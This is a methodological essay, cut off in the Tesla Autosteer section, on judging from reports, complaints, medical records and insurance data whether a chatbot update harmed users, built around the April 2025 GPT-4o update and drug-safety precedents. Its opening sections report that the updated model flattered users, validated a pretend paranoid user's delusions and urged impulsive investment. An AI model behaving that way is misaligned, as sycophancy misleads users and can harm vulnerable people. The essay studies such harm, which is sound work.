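# Inferring whether a model update caused user harm from observational data

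## The question and the rival explanations for a rise in reported harm

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. Over the following months, journalists and psychiatrists described a growing number of people who had become delusional or come to other harm during long conversations with ChatGPT. The update could have caused this rise in reports, but so could press coverage, a greater readiness to complain, or a growing and changing population of users.

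A model update is a change to the model, or to the instructions it runs under, that alters how a deployed product behaves. Companies make such changes often. OpenAI made five major ones to GPT-4o in about its first year. Anyone who wants to know whether an update hurt people usually has to work from observational data, meaning records of people whom no researcher assigned to one version or the other.

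### The April 2025 update

The fullest account of the episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May. The rollout began on 24 April and finished on 25 April. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's messages. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Each user therefore had the new model for between three and five days, and its instructions changed during the last part of that time.

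The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI said the model went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Users immediately posted examples. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) recounts one in which the model praised a joke business plan as genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. In another, the model praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

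OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to make the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward signal, a score that steers training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The system prompt change was a patch for this, but the old prompt is easy to mistake for the cause. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), sets the leaked texts side by side. The old one included an instruction to try to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison first blamed the old wording, then added a correction saying that OpenAI had confirmed it was not the cause and that other observers had reported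 the phrase had been there for much longer.

Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have anticipated the change. In its release notes for 25 April, the company mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds" and hoped that users would find the model more intuitive. Complaints about flattery began almost immediately, so the new behaviour and the publicity about it started within a day or two of each other, which makes them hard to separate by date.

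### Why nobody could count the people harmed

To say how many people the update harmed, one needs four things, and in the spring of 2025 nobody had all of them.

The exposure is which version a person used, when and how much. OpenAI's servers assigned the versions, and outsiders had no list of who got which. The outcome is the harmful event or state being counted, such as a hospital visit for self-harm. OpenAI had little more information about outcomes than outsiders did. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Before launch, OpenAI's trial of the update on a small number of users had measured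 whether people liked it, and the launch checks included no test for sycophancy.

A rate of harm also depends on the denominator, the number of people or amount of use over which harmful events are counted. OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. That figure is a rough denominator, since it counts both a person who asked for one recipe and a person who talked to the chatbot all night as one user, and it has no matching numerator. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Dividing 50 by 500 million would not give a meaningful rate, because the 50 are only the cases that reporters found, and the reporters did not confine their search to the days in late April when the update was live.

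The last requirement is the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same users over the same period without the update. This is the hardest to supply because no one can observe it. Many users would have shown signs of harm anyway. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate comes from a later model and a larger user base, so it gives only a rough sense of scale. But if the same share had held among 500 million users, about 350,000 people with such signs would have been using ChatGPT in any week of April 2025, even without the update. If the update had raised that number by a tenth, another 35,000 people would have shown such signs, and their individual case histories might not have distinguished them from the other 350,000.

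Researchers also have to choose what "without the update" means. OpenAI went back to the late March version, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so by his account the trouble began before April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Altman had started receiving strange emails from enraptured users in March. A study comparing the April and March versions could find no difference in harm without settling whether GPT-4o's sycophancy was hurting people, because both groups would have had a sycophantic model. A comparison with a 2024 version would address that broader worry, but it would also include the effects of everything else that had changed since.

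### Three questions about cause

"Did the update cause harm?" can mean at least three things:

- Did it raise the risk for people who were already using ChatGPT?
- Did it raise the total number of people harmed?
- Did it cause the injury of one particular person?

An update can change total harm without changing the risk to existing users, because it can change how many people use a product. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and one in a million comes to harm each month, which makes 100 people. An update makes the chatbot more appealing and 20 million more people join, while the risk stays at one in a million. Now 120 people come to harm each month, and the update caused the additional 20 cases if the newcomers would have been safe had they not joined. Such an increase in use is plausible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users in OpenAI's trial were more likely to return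 daily to the version the company later released.

An update can also keep the same people talking for longer. The review *Characterizing the spiral* cites work by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions. That is a correlation, and people deep in a delusion may talk more anyway. If endorsement does prolong conversations, an update could raise the risk per person without changing the risk per hour of use. The update would then look harmful in a study that divides harm by the number of users, but not in one that divides it by hours of use.

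The question about one person's injury is different, and courts hear about it most. Lawyers distinguish general causation (can this product cause this harm?) from specific causation (did it do so here?). *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for American judges, explains that epidemiology deals with general causation. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) illustrates the gap with a suit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a Pfizer drug, had given them type 2 diabetes. The court held that the women had not established general causation at daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 milligrams, but it was willing to consider it at 80. In the two test cases chosen for closer study, the women failed to establish specific causation.

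Good evidence about groups does not settle whether an exposure caused the outcome in an individual case. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) uses the example of Ann, who has a headache. A trial can help predict whether aspirin would help her, but if she takes it and recovers, the trial can't settle whether aspirin was the reason, since the headache might have gone away anyway. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) shows mathematically that even the best possible data on what an exposure does to groups will generally only place the probability of causation in an individual case between two bounds.

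Suppose a perfect experiment finds 15 harmed people per million with an update and 10 per million without it. If 10 people would have been harmed either way and the update added 5, the chance that it caused any given one of the 15 injuries is a third. If the update instead protected those 10 people and harmed 15 others, the chance is 100%. Both cases produce the same totals, as do many in between, so the experiment can only show that the chance lies between a third and 100%. In general, the lower bound is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it (here 1.5). The lower bound exceeds one half, which is roughly what a civil court means by "more likely than not", only when the relative risk exceeds 2. These bounds also assume that the injured person resembles the people in the experiment.

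Experts judging individual cases can also attribute harm to a treatment that did not cause it. The review *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators, who did not know which patients had received the drug, judged five deaths to be treatment-related, although three of the five patients had been taking a placebo.

These distinctions now matter in lawsuits. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, in addition to dozens of private suits. The states object to OpenAI designing ChatGPT, for all its users, to be agreeable and win their trust. A family suing over a death, however, has to connect the product to that particular death, and an estimate of an update's average effect provides only limited evidence of that connection.

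### What a count of reports is made of

Most of what outsiders have seen is reports: complaints, emails, news stories, lawsuits, notes in medical files. A simple identity connects them to harm:

reports = users × harm rate × reporting probability

The harm rate is the share of users who suffer the outcome in a given period, and the reporting probability is the chance that a harm leads to a report. In this invented example, an update has no effect on anyone's risk.

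| | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 150 million | × 1.5 |
| Harm rate | 1 per million | 1 per million | × 1 |
| People harmed | 100 | 150 | × 1.5 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 40% | × 4 |
| Reports | 10 | 60 | × 6 |

Reports have gone up sixfold, but the harm rate has not changed. The change in the harm rate is the change in reports divided by the product of the changes in users and in the reporting probability: 6 ÷ (1.5 × 4) = 1. If the reporting probability had only doubled, the same sixfold rise in reports would mean that the harm rate had doubled. If the reporting probability had gone up sixfold, it would mean that the harm rate had fallen by a third. The conclusion therefore depends on the reporting probability, which is the one quantity in the table that hardly anybody measures.

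Each rival explanation affects one of these terms. Growth raises the number of users. Stimulated reporting, in which publicity increases reports without any increase in the underlying events, raises the reporting probability. The harm rate is an average over all users, so it rises if more people with a history of psychosis start using the product, even if no one's own risk has changed. This is called a composition shift. Something other than the update may also have raised users' own risk. OpenAI had revised GPT-4o on 27 March and released two further models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April, and any of these changes could have contributed to a harm that surfaced in May.

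The product also did not cause every harm in the count. *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, which sets out a fuller model of this sort for drugs, defines risk as the fraction of exposures that an adverse event follows, and an event can follow an exposure by coincidence. The drug model also assumes that nobody reports the same episode twice and that every report describes something that really occurred. Both assumptions can fail for chatbots. One death can lead to a lawsuit, a complaint and a dozen news stories, and the user who pretended to have paranoid delusions produced a widely read report that involved no actual harm.

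More than one of these explanations could fit the results of a recent hospital study. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched psychiatric notes at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for mentions of AI. Among some 216,000 patients, they found 28 in whom chatbot use had apparently worsened psychosis. In 24 of the 28, the interaction was recorded after May 2024, when GPT-4o was released.

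The notes ran from December 2022 to mid-April 2026, and about 57% of that period came after the release, so an even spread over time would have put 16 of the 28 cases there. The other eight cases after the release have several possible explanations. More people were using chatbots, and clinicians who had read about AI psychosis had a reason to ask about it and record the answer. Only 15 of the 28 records name ChatGPT as the product. Bergson and colleagues note that the rise coincides with GPT-4o's sycophancy, but they say their design cannot establish causation and list ascertainment bias (finding more cases because one looks harder) among its limitations.

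### The two paths from an update to a report

A model update could increase reports of harm in two ways. The change in the model's behaviour could harm some users, and some of them or their relatives then report it. The update could also attract publicity, which prompts people to report harms they would otherwise have kept to themselves or put down to something else.

The experience of Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist who warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, shows how hard it can be to separate an update's effect from that of publicity. The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks* reports that monthly views of Østergaard's original article rose from about 100 to more than 1,300, that Østergaard received many emails from affected users and their families, and that Østergaard saw the update of 25 April as the turning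 point. But PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* places the jump in views between May and June, weeks after the update had been withdrawn and alongside a spike in news coverage. The delay does not rule out an effect, since delusions can take time to develop and families can take time to write, but it fits publicity at least as well. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions but considers that personal opinion uninteresting until someone has tested it.

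An analyst can correct for publicity, say by counting news stories and subtracting their influence, if the publicity arose independently of any harm. But harm can also cause publicity. Hospitalisations can lead to news stories, which then bring in further reports. Publicity is then a mediator, a link in the causal chain from harm to reports, and subtracting its influence removes part of the real effect too. An update that hurt many people, and made the news for that reason, could appear harmless.

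Publicity might also cause distress directly. A person who has confided in a chatbot for months may be upset to read that it has been telling everyone what they want to hear. Correcting the model can upset users too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users told the company that they felt as if they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. This distress is real harm, and in a sense the update or its withdrawal caused it, but it is not evidence that sycophantic answers are dangerous. A researcher has to decide beforehand whether to count it.

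### Experiments and their substitutes

A randomised experiment deals with most of this by letting chance decide who gets the update. Every user has two possible outcomes, one with the new version and one with the old, and nobody ever sees both. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including things no one measured, so the group on the old version shows what would have happened to the other group without the update. Apart from chance variation, the difference in harm between the groups is the average effect of the update. Without random assignment, there may be a confounder, something that affects both which version people use and how they fare. For instance, heavy users might switch to a new model sooner and also be more prone to crises.

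Quasi-experimental designs use comparisons that arise without random assignment, such as the same population before the update, a country that received it later, or users who just missed qualifying for it. For example, if monthly harms rise from 10 to 16 per million among updated users and from 10 to 13 among users still on the old version, a before-and-after comparison would attribute 6 extra harms per million to the update. Subtracting the other group's rise, as an estimate of what would have happened anyway, leaves 3. The smaller estimate is better only if harms in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. Every quasi-experimental design depends on an assumption of this kind. Data from earlier months can make the assumption more or less believable but cannot prove it, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the updated users without the update.

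## What reports, complaints and case files can show

Outsiders trying to judge the GPT-4o update had little evidence besides reports. Drug regulators have worked for decades with similar evidence, called spontaneous reports, in which doctors and patients describe suspected side effects. In some cases, researchers later checked these against better records, so we can see how accurate the reports were.

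### How a wave of reports forms

Someone who feels unwell after taking a tablet will report it only if they suspect the tablet, know where to write and think it worth the trouble. News coverage makes each of these more likely, and the resulting increase in reports is called stimulated reporting. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, which uses reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a notoriety effect, in which reports of a newly identified side effect increase. Reports about similar drugs can increase as well. If this happens with chatbots, press coverage of ChatGPT would also raise complaints about its competitors. Subtracting the competitors' rise from ChatGPT's would then remove some of the effect of publicity, but probably not all, since most of the coverage was about ChatGPT.

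Reports can also increase because reporting rules have changed. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a study of ADHD drugs in Germany from 2013 to 2022, attributes a rise in reports between 2017 and 2018 to legislation that changed companies' duty to forward non-serious cases. Most of the additional reports came from consumers and described non-serious reactions. A new complaint form for a chatbot could also increase reports.

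Newness alone may produce a wave of reports. In the Weber effect, named after a 1984 paper on anti-inflammatory drugs, reports rise after a drug's launch, peak one to two years later and then decline. Complaints about a harmless update could peak early for the same reason, but the pattern is too irregular to correct for by subtracting a standard curve. *Diverging Safety Signals*, a European study of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, finds the effect in only one. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues, 2015) examined five drugs and found that reports about three of them peaked within six months. During those months, Japanese drug companies send representatives to hospitals every two to four weeks to ask about side effects, and the visits may have brought the peak forward. The study could not test this because every drug in it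 had such visits.

An early peak might also be partly real, because the first patients to receive a new drug are sometimes the sickest. Matsuda and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain their results. Sicker patients should have had more serious reactions, yet for all five drugs serious reactions made up a smaller share of reports in the first six months than later.

Knowing how many people were exposed would settle many of these questions, but spontaneous reports don't include that number. In the Japanese study, reports about the osteoporosis drug eldecalcitol rose again more than a year after launch. The researchers attributed this mainly to a jump in prescriptions after the authorities lifted a rule limiting each one to two weeks' supply. To someone unaware of that change, the second rise could have looked like a new danger.

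### What reports do well

Reports are useful for finding out that a kind of harm exists and what it looks like, so researchers can use them to decide what to measure. This doesn't require a denominator, as a count of harms would.

*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a 2026 review by Chung and colleagues of 36 chatbot cases reported in the media. The harm followed anything from less than 48 hours to weeks or months of use, often for several hours a day. The three to five days of the April 2025 update would therefore have been long enough for the new model to harm some people, while others might have begun a decline in those days that nobody noticed until the summer. A study that counted only the harms of late April would miss the second group. The review also found severe outcomes disproportionately among adolescents, but this is much weaker evidence,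 because journalists may be more likely to cover a teenager's death.

Medical notes can add clinical detail. Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use, Bergson and colleagues found that 17 were in their first psychotic episode. They classified the chatbot as an amplifier of symptoms in 18 cases, and in only three as the trigger of new symptoms in someone previously healthy. A larger study might therefore follow people in the early stages of psychosis and look for worsening as well as onset. (Some caution is in order about the first-episode figure, since clinicians may question a new patient at greater length and so hear more about chatbots.)

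### The Levothyrox wave

The change to Levothyrox, a synthetic thyroid hormone (levothyroxine), is more like a model update than a new drug launch is, because millions of people in France were already taking the drug when its manufacturer, Merck, changed it under the same name. The French medicines regulator, ANSM, had asked Merck to make the tablets more stable in storage. Merck replaced their lactose with mannitol and citric acid but kept the same active ingredient. Pharmacies began selling the new formula on 27 March 2017, and about 2.5 million people had received it by the end of June. France had no other levothyroxine tablet until October, so patients had as little choice of version as ChatGPT's users did.

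ANSM expected some trouble, since small differences in the dose of this hormone can upset a patient's thyroid balance. It opened a safety investigation before the launch and recommended blood tests for vulnerable patients, but it did not expect so many reports. According to ANSM's *Enquête officielle LEVOTHYROX* (2017), Merck's monthly tally of side effects rose from 52 in January to 1,303 in June and 6,947 in August. In August patients also began reporting in large numbers through a website that the health ministry had opened in March, when the new formula went on sale. Patients supplied 92.4% of the cases in the national database.

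By the end of November, the database held 17,310 reports, or 0.75% of the people exposed, according to ANSM's *Enquête officielle (2ème présentation) LEVOTHYROX* (2018). Most described fatigue, headaches, insomnia, dizziness, muscle pain or hair loss. Patients had also reported all of these symptoms on the old formula, but far less often.

Some of the reports described a measurable problem. In 1,745 of the later cases, ANSM had results from before and after the switch for TSH, a hormone that shows whether the thyroid dose is right. After the switch, the results indicated an underactive thyroid in 23% of these cases and an overactive one in 10%, nearly 600 people in total. The other 67% had normal results but much the same symptoms. Judging whether the switch caused the abnormal results still requires a comparison with the old formula, on which, ANSM notes, properly treated patients also sometimes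 lost their thyroid balance.

### What the insurance records showed

France could go beyond the reports because its national health insurance data record who collected which drug and when. EPI-PHARE, a public body that studies drug safety, used these data for a cohort study, *Impact of Levothyrox formulation change on health and healthcare use in France* (2019), which followed two groups of patients over time and compared what happened to them. The researchers took everyone aged 18 to 85 who had used Levothyrox in 2016 or 2017 and split them at random into two pools, so that nobody could appear in both groups. They drew 1,037,553 patients who started the new formula between April and June 2017 from one pool. They matched each one to a patient in the other pool who had taken the old formula in 2016, using personal characteristics, details of the thyroid treatment and the date of dispensing.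 They then followed the new-formula group to the end of 2017 and the old-formula group to the end of 2016, for 7.5 months on average.

The calendar year determined which formula people took, so this was not an experiment despite the random split. Anything else that differed between 2016 and 2017 could also have affected the results. To check for this, the researchers looked at patients taking diabetes tablets, whom the new Levothyrox formula could not have affected. If outcomes also change in such a group, called a negative control, something other than the formula is probably responsible.

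The results are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event occurs in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. For hospitalisation the ratio was 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval (the margin for chance) of 0.94 to 0.96, so patients on the new formula had a slightly lower risk. For death it was 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02), which is compatible with no difference. For sick leave of at least a week it was 1.02 (1.01 to 1.04), a 2% increase, but sick leave rose by a similar amount among the diabetes patients.

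Doctor visits did increase, from an average of 6.08 per patient to 6.20. That is only 2%, but it adds up to about 125,000 more visits across a million patients. Only visits to general practitioners and endocrinologists increased, and only in August, September and October 2017. Most patients had switched months earlier, and levothyroxine reaches a steady level in the body within four to six weeks of a change in dose. If the tablets had been making large numbers of people ill, one would expect more visits in May, June and July as well.

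This is strong evidence against widespread serious harm. It is much weaker evidence about fatigue or hair loss, which seldom put anyone in hospital. EPI-PHARE's *Consequences of switching to the new Levothyrox formula in France* (2019) covers prescriptions, which are a somewhat better guide to milder symptoms. Patients did not use more painkillers or more drugs for migraine, vertigo or diarrhoea, but they used relatively more benzodiazepines, a class of tranquillisers. The researchers concluded that their results did not support the idea that the new formula was itself toxic. They thought the results instead reflected the difficulties some patients had with the change, including the lack of information about it.

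A study of averages can also miss harm to a small group. Suppose the new formula had doubled the risk of hospitalisation for the 0.75% of patients who reported side effects and left everyone else's risk unchanged. The average risk would have risen by 0.75%, giving a hazard ratio of 1.0075. The study could not have detected so small an increase. Its estimated hazard ratio was 5% below 1, and replacing lactose with mannitol is unlikely to have kept people out of hospital, so other differences between the two years evidently had a much larger effect. The same difficulty would arise with a chatbot update that endangered only a small minority of users.

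### When did the symptoms begin?

Many patients said their symptoms had started before the publicity, which is a serious objection to blaming publicity for the Levothyrox wave. ANSM, the regulator, found support for this when it plotted the cases by date of first symptom. They peaked in June and July, before patients began reporting in large numbers. ANSM took this to suggest that any side effects appeared soon after the switch.

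But a harmless tablet could produce the same peak. Patients could blame the new formula only for symptoms that began after they switched to it, and they could report only symptoms that had already begun. Both limits push the onset dates of reported symptoms towards early summer. In the invented example below, the people who will eventually file reports develop 100 ordinary symptoms every month, whatever tablet they take. They switch to the new formula between April and June, and 40% report in mid-August, 40% in mid-September and 20% in mid-October.

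| Month in which the symptom began | Future reporters already on the new formula | Symptoms they attribute to it and report |
|---|---|---|
| April | 30% | 30 |
| May | 60% | 60 |
| June | 100% | 100 |
| July | 100% | 100 |
| August | 100% | 80 |
| September | 100% | 40 |
| October | 100% | 10 |

The August figure is 80 because people who report in mid-August can include only symptoms from the first half of the month. Reported onsets peak in June and July even though the tablet had no effect.

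Recall errors could sharpen the peak. Most patients were dating vague symptoms, such as tiredness, weeks or months later. The boxes had changed colour along with the formula, which gave patients a memorable change that they could use to date when their symptoms began.

Merck's monthly tally is harder to dismiss, because it had risen 25-fold by June and then quadrupled in July. The regulator's table does not specify whether these are the months in which people reported or the months in which their symptoms began. If they are reporting months, the rise was well under way before August. If they are onset months, the tally has the same weakness as the onset dates. Even early reports would not prove toxicity, since doctors had received a letter about the change and patients had a new website for complaints, and either could have prompted reports.

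Doctor visits provide a better test because the insurance system recorded their dates at the time. Visits increased from August, when the mass reporting began, and not in June and July, when the symptoms supposedly started. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because some patients may have put up with their symptoms until the news gave them a reason to see a doctor. The new formula probably upset the thyroid balance of a limited number of patients, and many more came to blame it for symptoms they would have had anyway.

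Each chatbot case file should include the dates when the person first had the new version, when the trouble began and when they reported it. Where possible, the date the trouble began should come from something written at the time, such as a message or a clinic note.

### Television and the New Zealand drug switches

In France the change of formula and the publicity came within months of each other. They were further apart in New Zealand, where the government's drug-buying agency moved 45,000 patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in 2017. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the adverse reaction reports that reached the national monitoring centre. Reports averaged 6 a month in the five months before any coverage, and 25.5 a month during a run of newspaper stories in early 2018.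 One News, the country's most-watched news programme, then broadcast four items between September and the end of November, and reports averaged 79.25 a month from September to December.

Reports fell as quickly as they had risen. Of the 341 reports from August 2018 to March 2019, 317 came in the four months of television coverage, and the other four months averaged 6 each. Patients had been taking the generic since the previous year, so a sudden change in the drug's effects is a poor explanation for four months in which reports averaged 13 times their original level.

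MacKrill and colleagues interpret the rise as a nocebo effect, in which people who expect a medicine to harm them develop symptoms or blame it for ordinary ones. Their data are also compatible with stimulated reporting, in which publicity prompts patients to report symptoms they already had, some of which could have been real side effects of the switch. The researchers cite an estimate that national databases receive fewer than 10% of adverse reactions, so many earlier symptoms could have gone unreported. We can tell from the New Zealand figures that publicity can determine when reports arrive, but not whether the reported harms were real.

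The kinds of symptoms reported are only a partial guide. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the bulletins had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24. Reports of dizziness, which they had not mentioned, rose from 0.2 to 7, and of irritability from 0.2 to 4.75. The coverage seems to have encouraged reports of all sorts, especially of symptoms it had mentioned. There was also a feedback loop, since the second bulletin announced that more than 200 people had already reported reactions. News coverage of ChatGPT's troubles could likewise have increased reports that resembled the published stories.

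An earlier scare in New Zealand concerned Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet that looked different after its production moved to another plant. MacKrill and colleagues report that adverse reaction reports increased by 1,866%, or nearly 20-fold, after the first television story. Patients could see that the tablet had changed, just as users could see the change in GPT-4o's manner in April 2025. Seeing the change probably made users more likely to connect it with whatever else was going wrong. An equally important problem is that an update that made a chatbot more dangerous without making it noticeably different might produce hardly any reports.

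### Searching hospital notes for chatbots

Researchers who search medical records at least know how many patients they have searched. Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist who had warned about chatbots and delusions in 2023, led one such search in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. His team searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings (Petrova 2026, *AI and mental health*). They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of them. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders, where patients had used chatbots to count calories. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

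The Vanderbilt search covered more patients and found fewer cases:

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients searched | nearly 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Period of the notes | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Harm counted | any worsening of mental illness | worsening of psychosis |
| Cases | 38 | 28 |
| Cases as a share of patients | 0.07% | 0.013% |

Much of the fivefold gap exists because the teams counted different things. Counting only the 11 Danish cases with delusions lowers the Danish share to 0.02%, which is not far from Vanderbilt's.

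Neither percentage is the risk of using a chatbot, because the denominator is psychiatric patients and nobody knows how many of them used one. Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% is the share of patients in whom a clinician recorded harm from a chatbot over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% is the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whatever the cause. Given these differences, it is hard to see why the first figure should "converge with" the second, as Bergson and colleagues write.

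Entries about potentially harmful use in the Danish notes clearly increased over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that part of this increase is probably due to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. Østergaard also calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", because staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. This under-recording means that the true number of cases is higher than 38, but it does not make the upward trend more credible, because the trend could still come from staff recording a larger share of the cases.

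Counting harmless mentions of chatbots can partly test whether staff were simply writing more about AI. If they were, notes about recipes and homework should have increased along with notes about delusions. A faster rise in harmful mentions would suggest an additional cause, though not necessarily more harm, since staff might have begun to listen for delusions in particular. Both teams sorted their notes into harmful and harmless use, so they could plot the two by month. But with 28 or 38 cases spread over several years, the monthly counts would be too small to detect the effect of an update that lasted less than a week.

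Because recorded cases are so rare, it is hard to learn much from their absence in any one clinic. The psychiatrist John Torous, who specialises in psychosis, said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. At Vanderbilt's rate, a service with 1,000 patients would have about 0.13 recorded cases in three years on average, so most psychiatrists would see no wave even if the Vanderbilt figure were several times too low.

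### Incident databases

Several organisations now collect AI incidents in public databases. Where the entries come from news stories, the count depends on what journalists cover and when, so it can't be read directly as a time series of harm. For example, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that includes the Danish study. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), treats the study as one incident dated February 2026. The patients' notes dated from 2022 to 2025, so anyone who plotted incidents by entry date would place the harm months or years too late and count 38 patients as one event.

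The monitor's explanation for the label is that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides, although the Danish researchers had said that their study did not document a direct causal relationship. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents do not represent its official views, and part of the entry is marked as AI-generated. Still, a researcher who used such entries as data would adopt a causal claim that the original researchers had declined to make.

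### Rising standards

Complaints can also increase because people come to expect more. This is hard to detect in ordinary complaints, such as app-store reviews and Reddit posts, because the product usually changes along with the expectations. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) instead analyses votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The 1,260,967 votes were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on the website Chatbot Arena, where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, call it a tie or say both are bad.

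For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. In the fourteen pairs that people had judged often in both years, the share went from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start, so they had not lost the ability to tell good answers from worse ones.

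A changing population of voters does not seem to be the main reason for this result. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. The later newcomers arrived, the harsher they were from their first recorded vote. Controlling for the prompts' language, content and difficulty reduced the overall trend only slightly, to 1.63 points. The data are limited because they identify voters by network address and omit the text of the prompts. They also cannot show whether people had raised their standards or become better at spotting flaws.

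Voting that two answers are bad is very different from reporting an injury. Higher expectations might affect whether a user describes a conversation as manipulative or merely annoying, but they would not put anyone in hospital. The drift was also slow. At 1.71 points a month, it would amount to about a quarter of a point over four days, so rising standards cannot explain the burst of complaints that began almost as soon as the April update went out. They could more plausibly contribute to a rise over many months.

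Chen and colleagues also tested a way to remove the drift. Seventeen of the eighteen models with enough votes appeared to be getting worse, although none had changed, and "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. The researchers used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how harshly people were judging each month, then subtracted that estimate, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month. A company could apply the same method to an update by having people judge the old version in the same weeks as the new one, without telling them which was which.

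## Establishing which version people used and whether it behaved differently

The Chatbot Arena votes came with a label for each model's version, but data on harm seldom include one. Comparing people on a new version with people on the old one, or the same people before and after a switch, requires a dated record of which version each person used.

Mistakes in this record often make an effect look smaller. Suppose a chatbot's users suffer 10 crises a day, and an update that is live for four days in April doubles the number to 20. The month's total is 26 × 10 + 4 × 20 = 340 crises instead of 300. Someone who knew only that the update came out in April would find a 13% rise and might attribute it to chance, whereas the exact dates would let them see that crises had doubled. Mistakes can also create an apparent effect where there is none or reverse a real one, and this may have happened when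 the US road safety regulator compared crashes before and after an update to Tesla's cars.

### Tesla Autosteer and the missing miles

Tesla updates its cars' software over the air, much as AI companies update chatbots. Autosteer, the part of the Autopilot driver assistance system that keeps a car in its lane, reached many cars this way. After a driver using Autopilot died in Florida in May 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), covered 43,781 cars and identified no defect. NHTSA also announced that the cars' crash rate had dropped by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed.

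NHTSA did not publish the numbers behind this claim. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland consultancy, sued for the data and received it in November 2018, 22 months after the announcement. It published its reanalysis as *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). NHTSA had divided the number of crashes that set off an airbag by the miles driven. The rate it calculated fell 39%, from 1.33 crashes per million miles before installation (86 crashes in 64.8 million miles) to 0.81 afterwards (192 crashes in 235.9 million miles).

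NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage at installation, but Tesla supplied the last reading before installation and the first reading after it. Where the two readings match, they give the exact mileage at installation. For most cars, the readings differed or at least one was missing, so they did not give the exact mileage.

| Readings around installation | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
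|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they match | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
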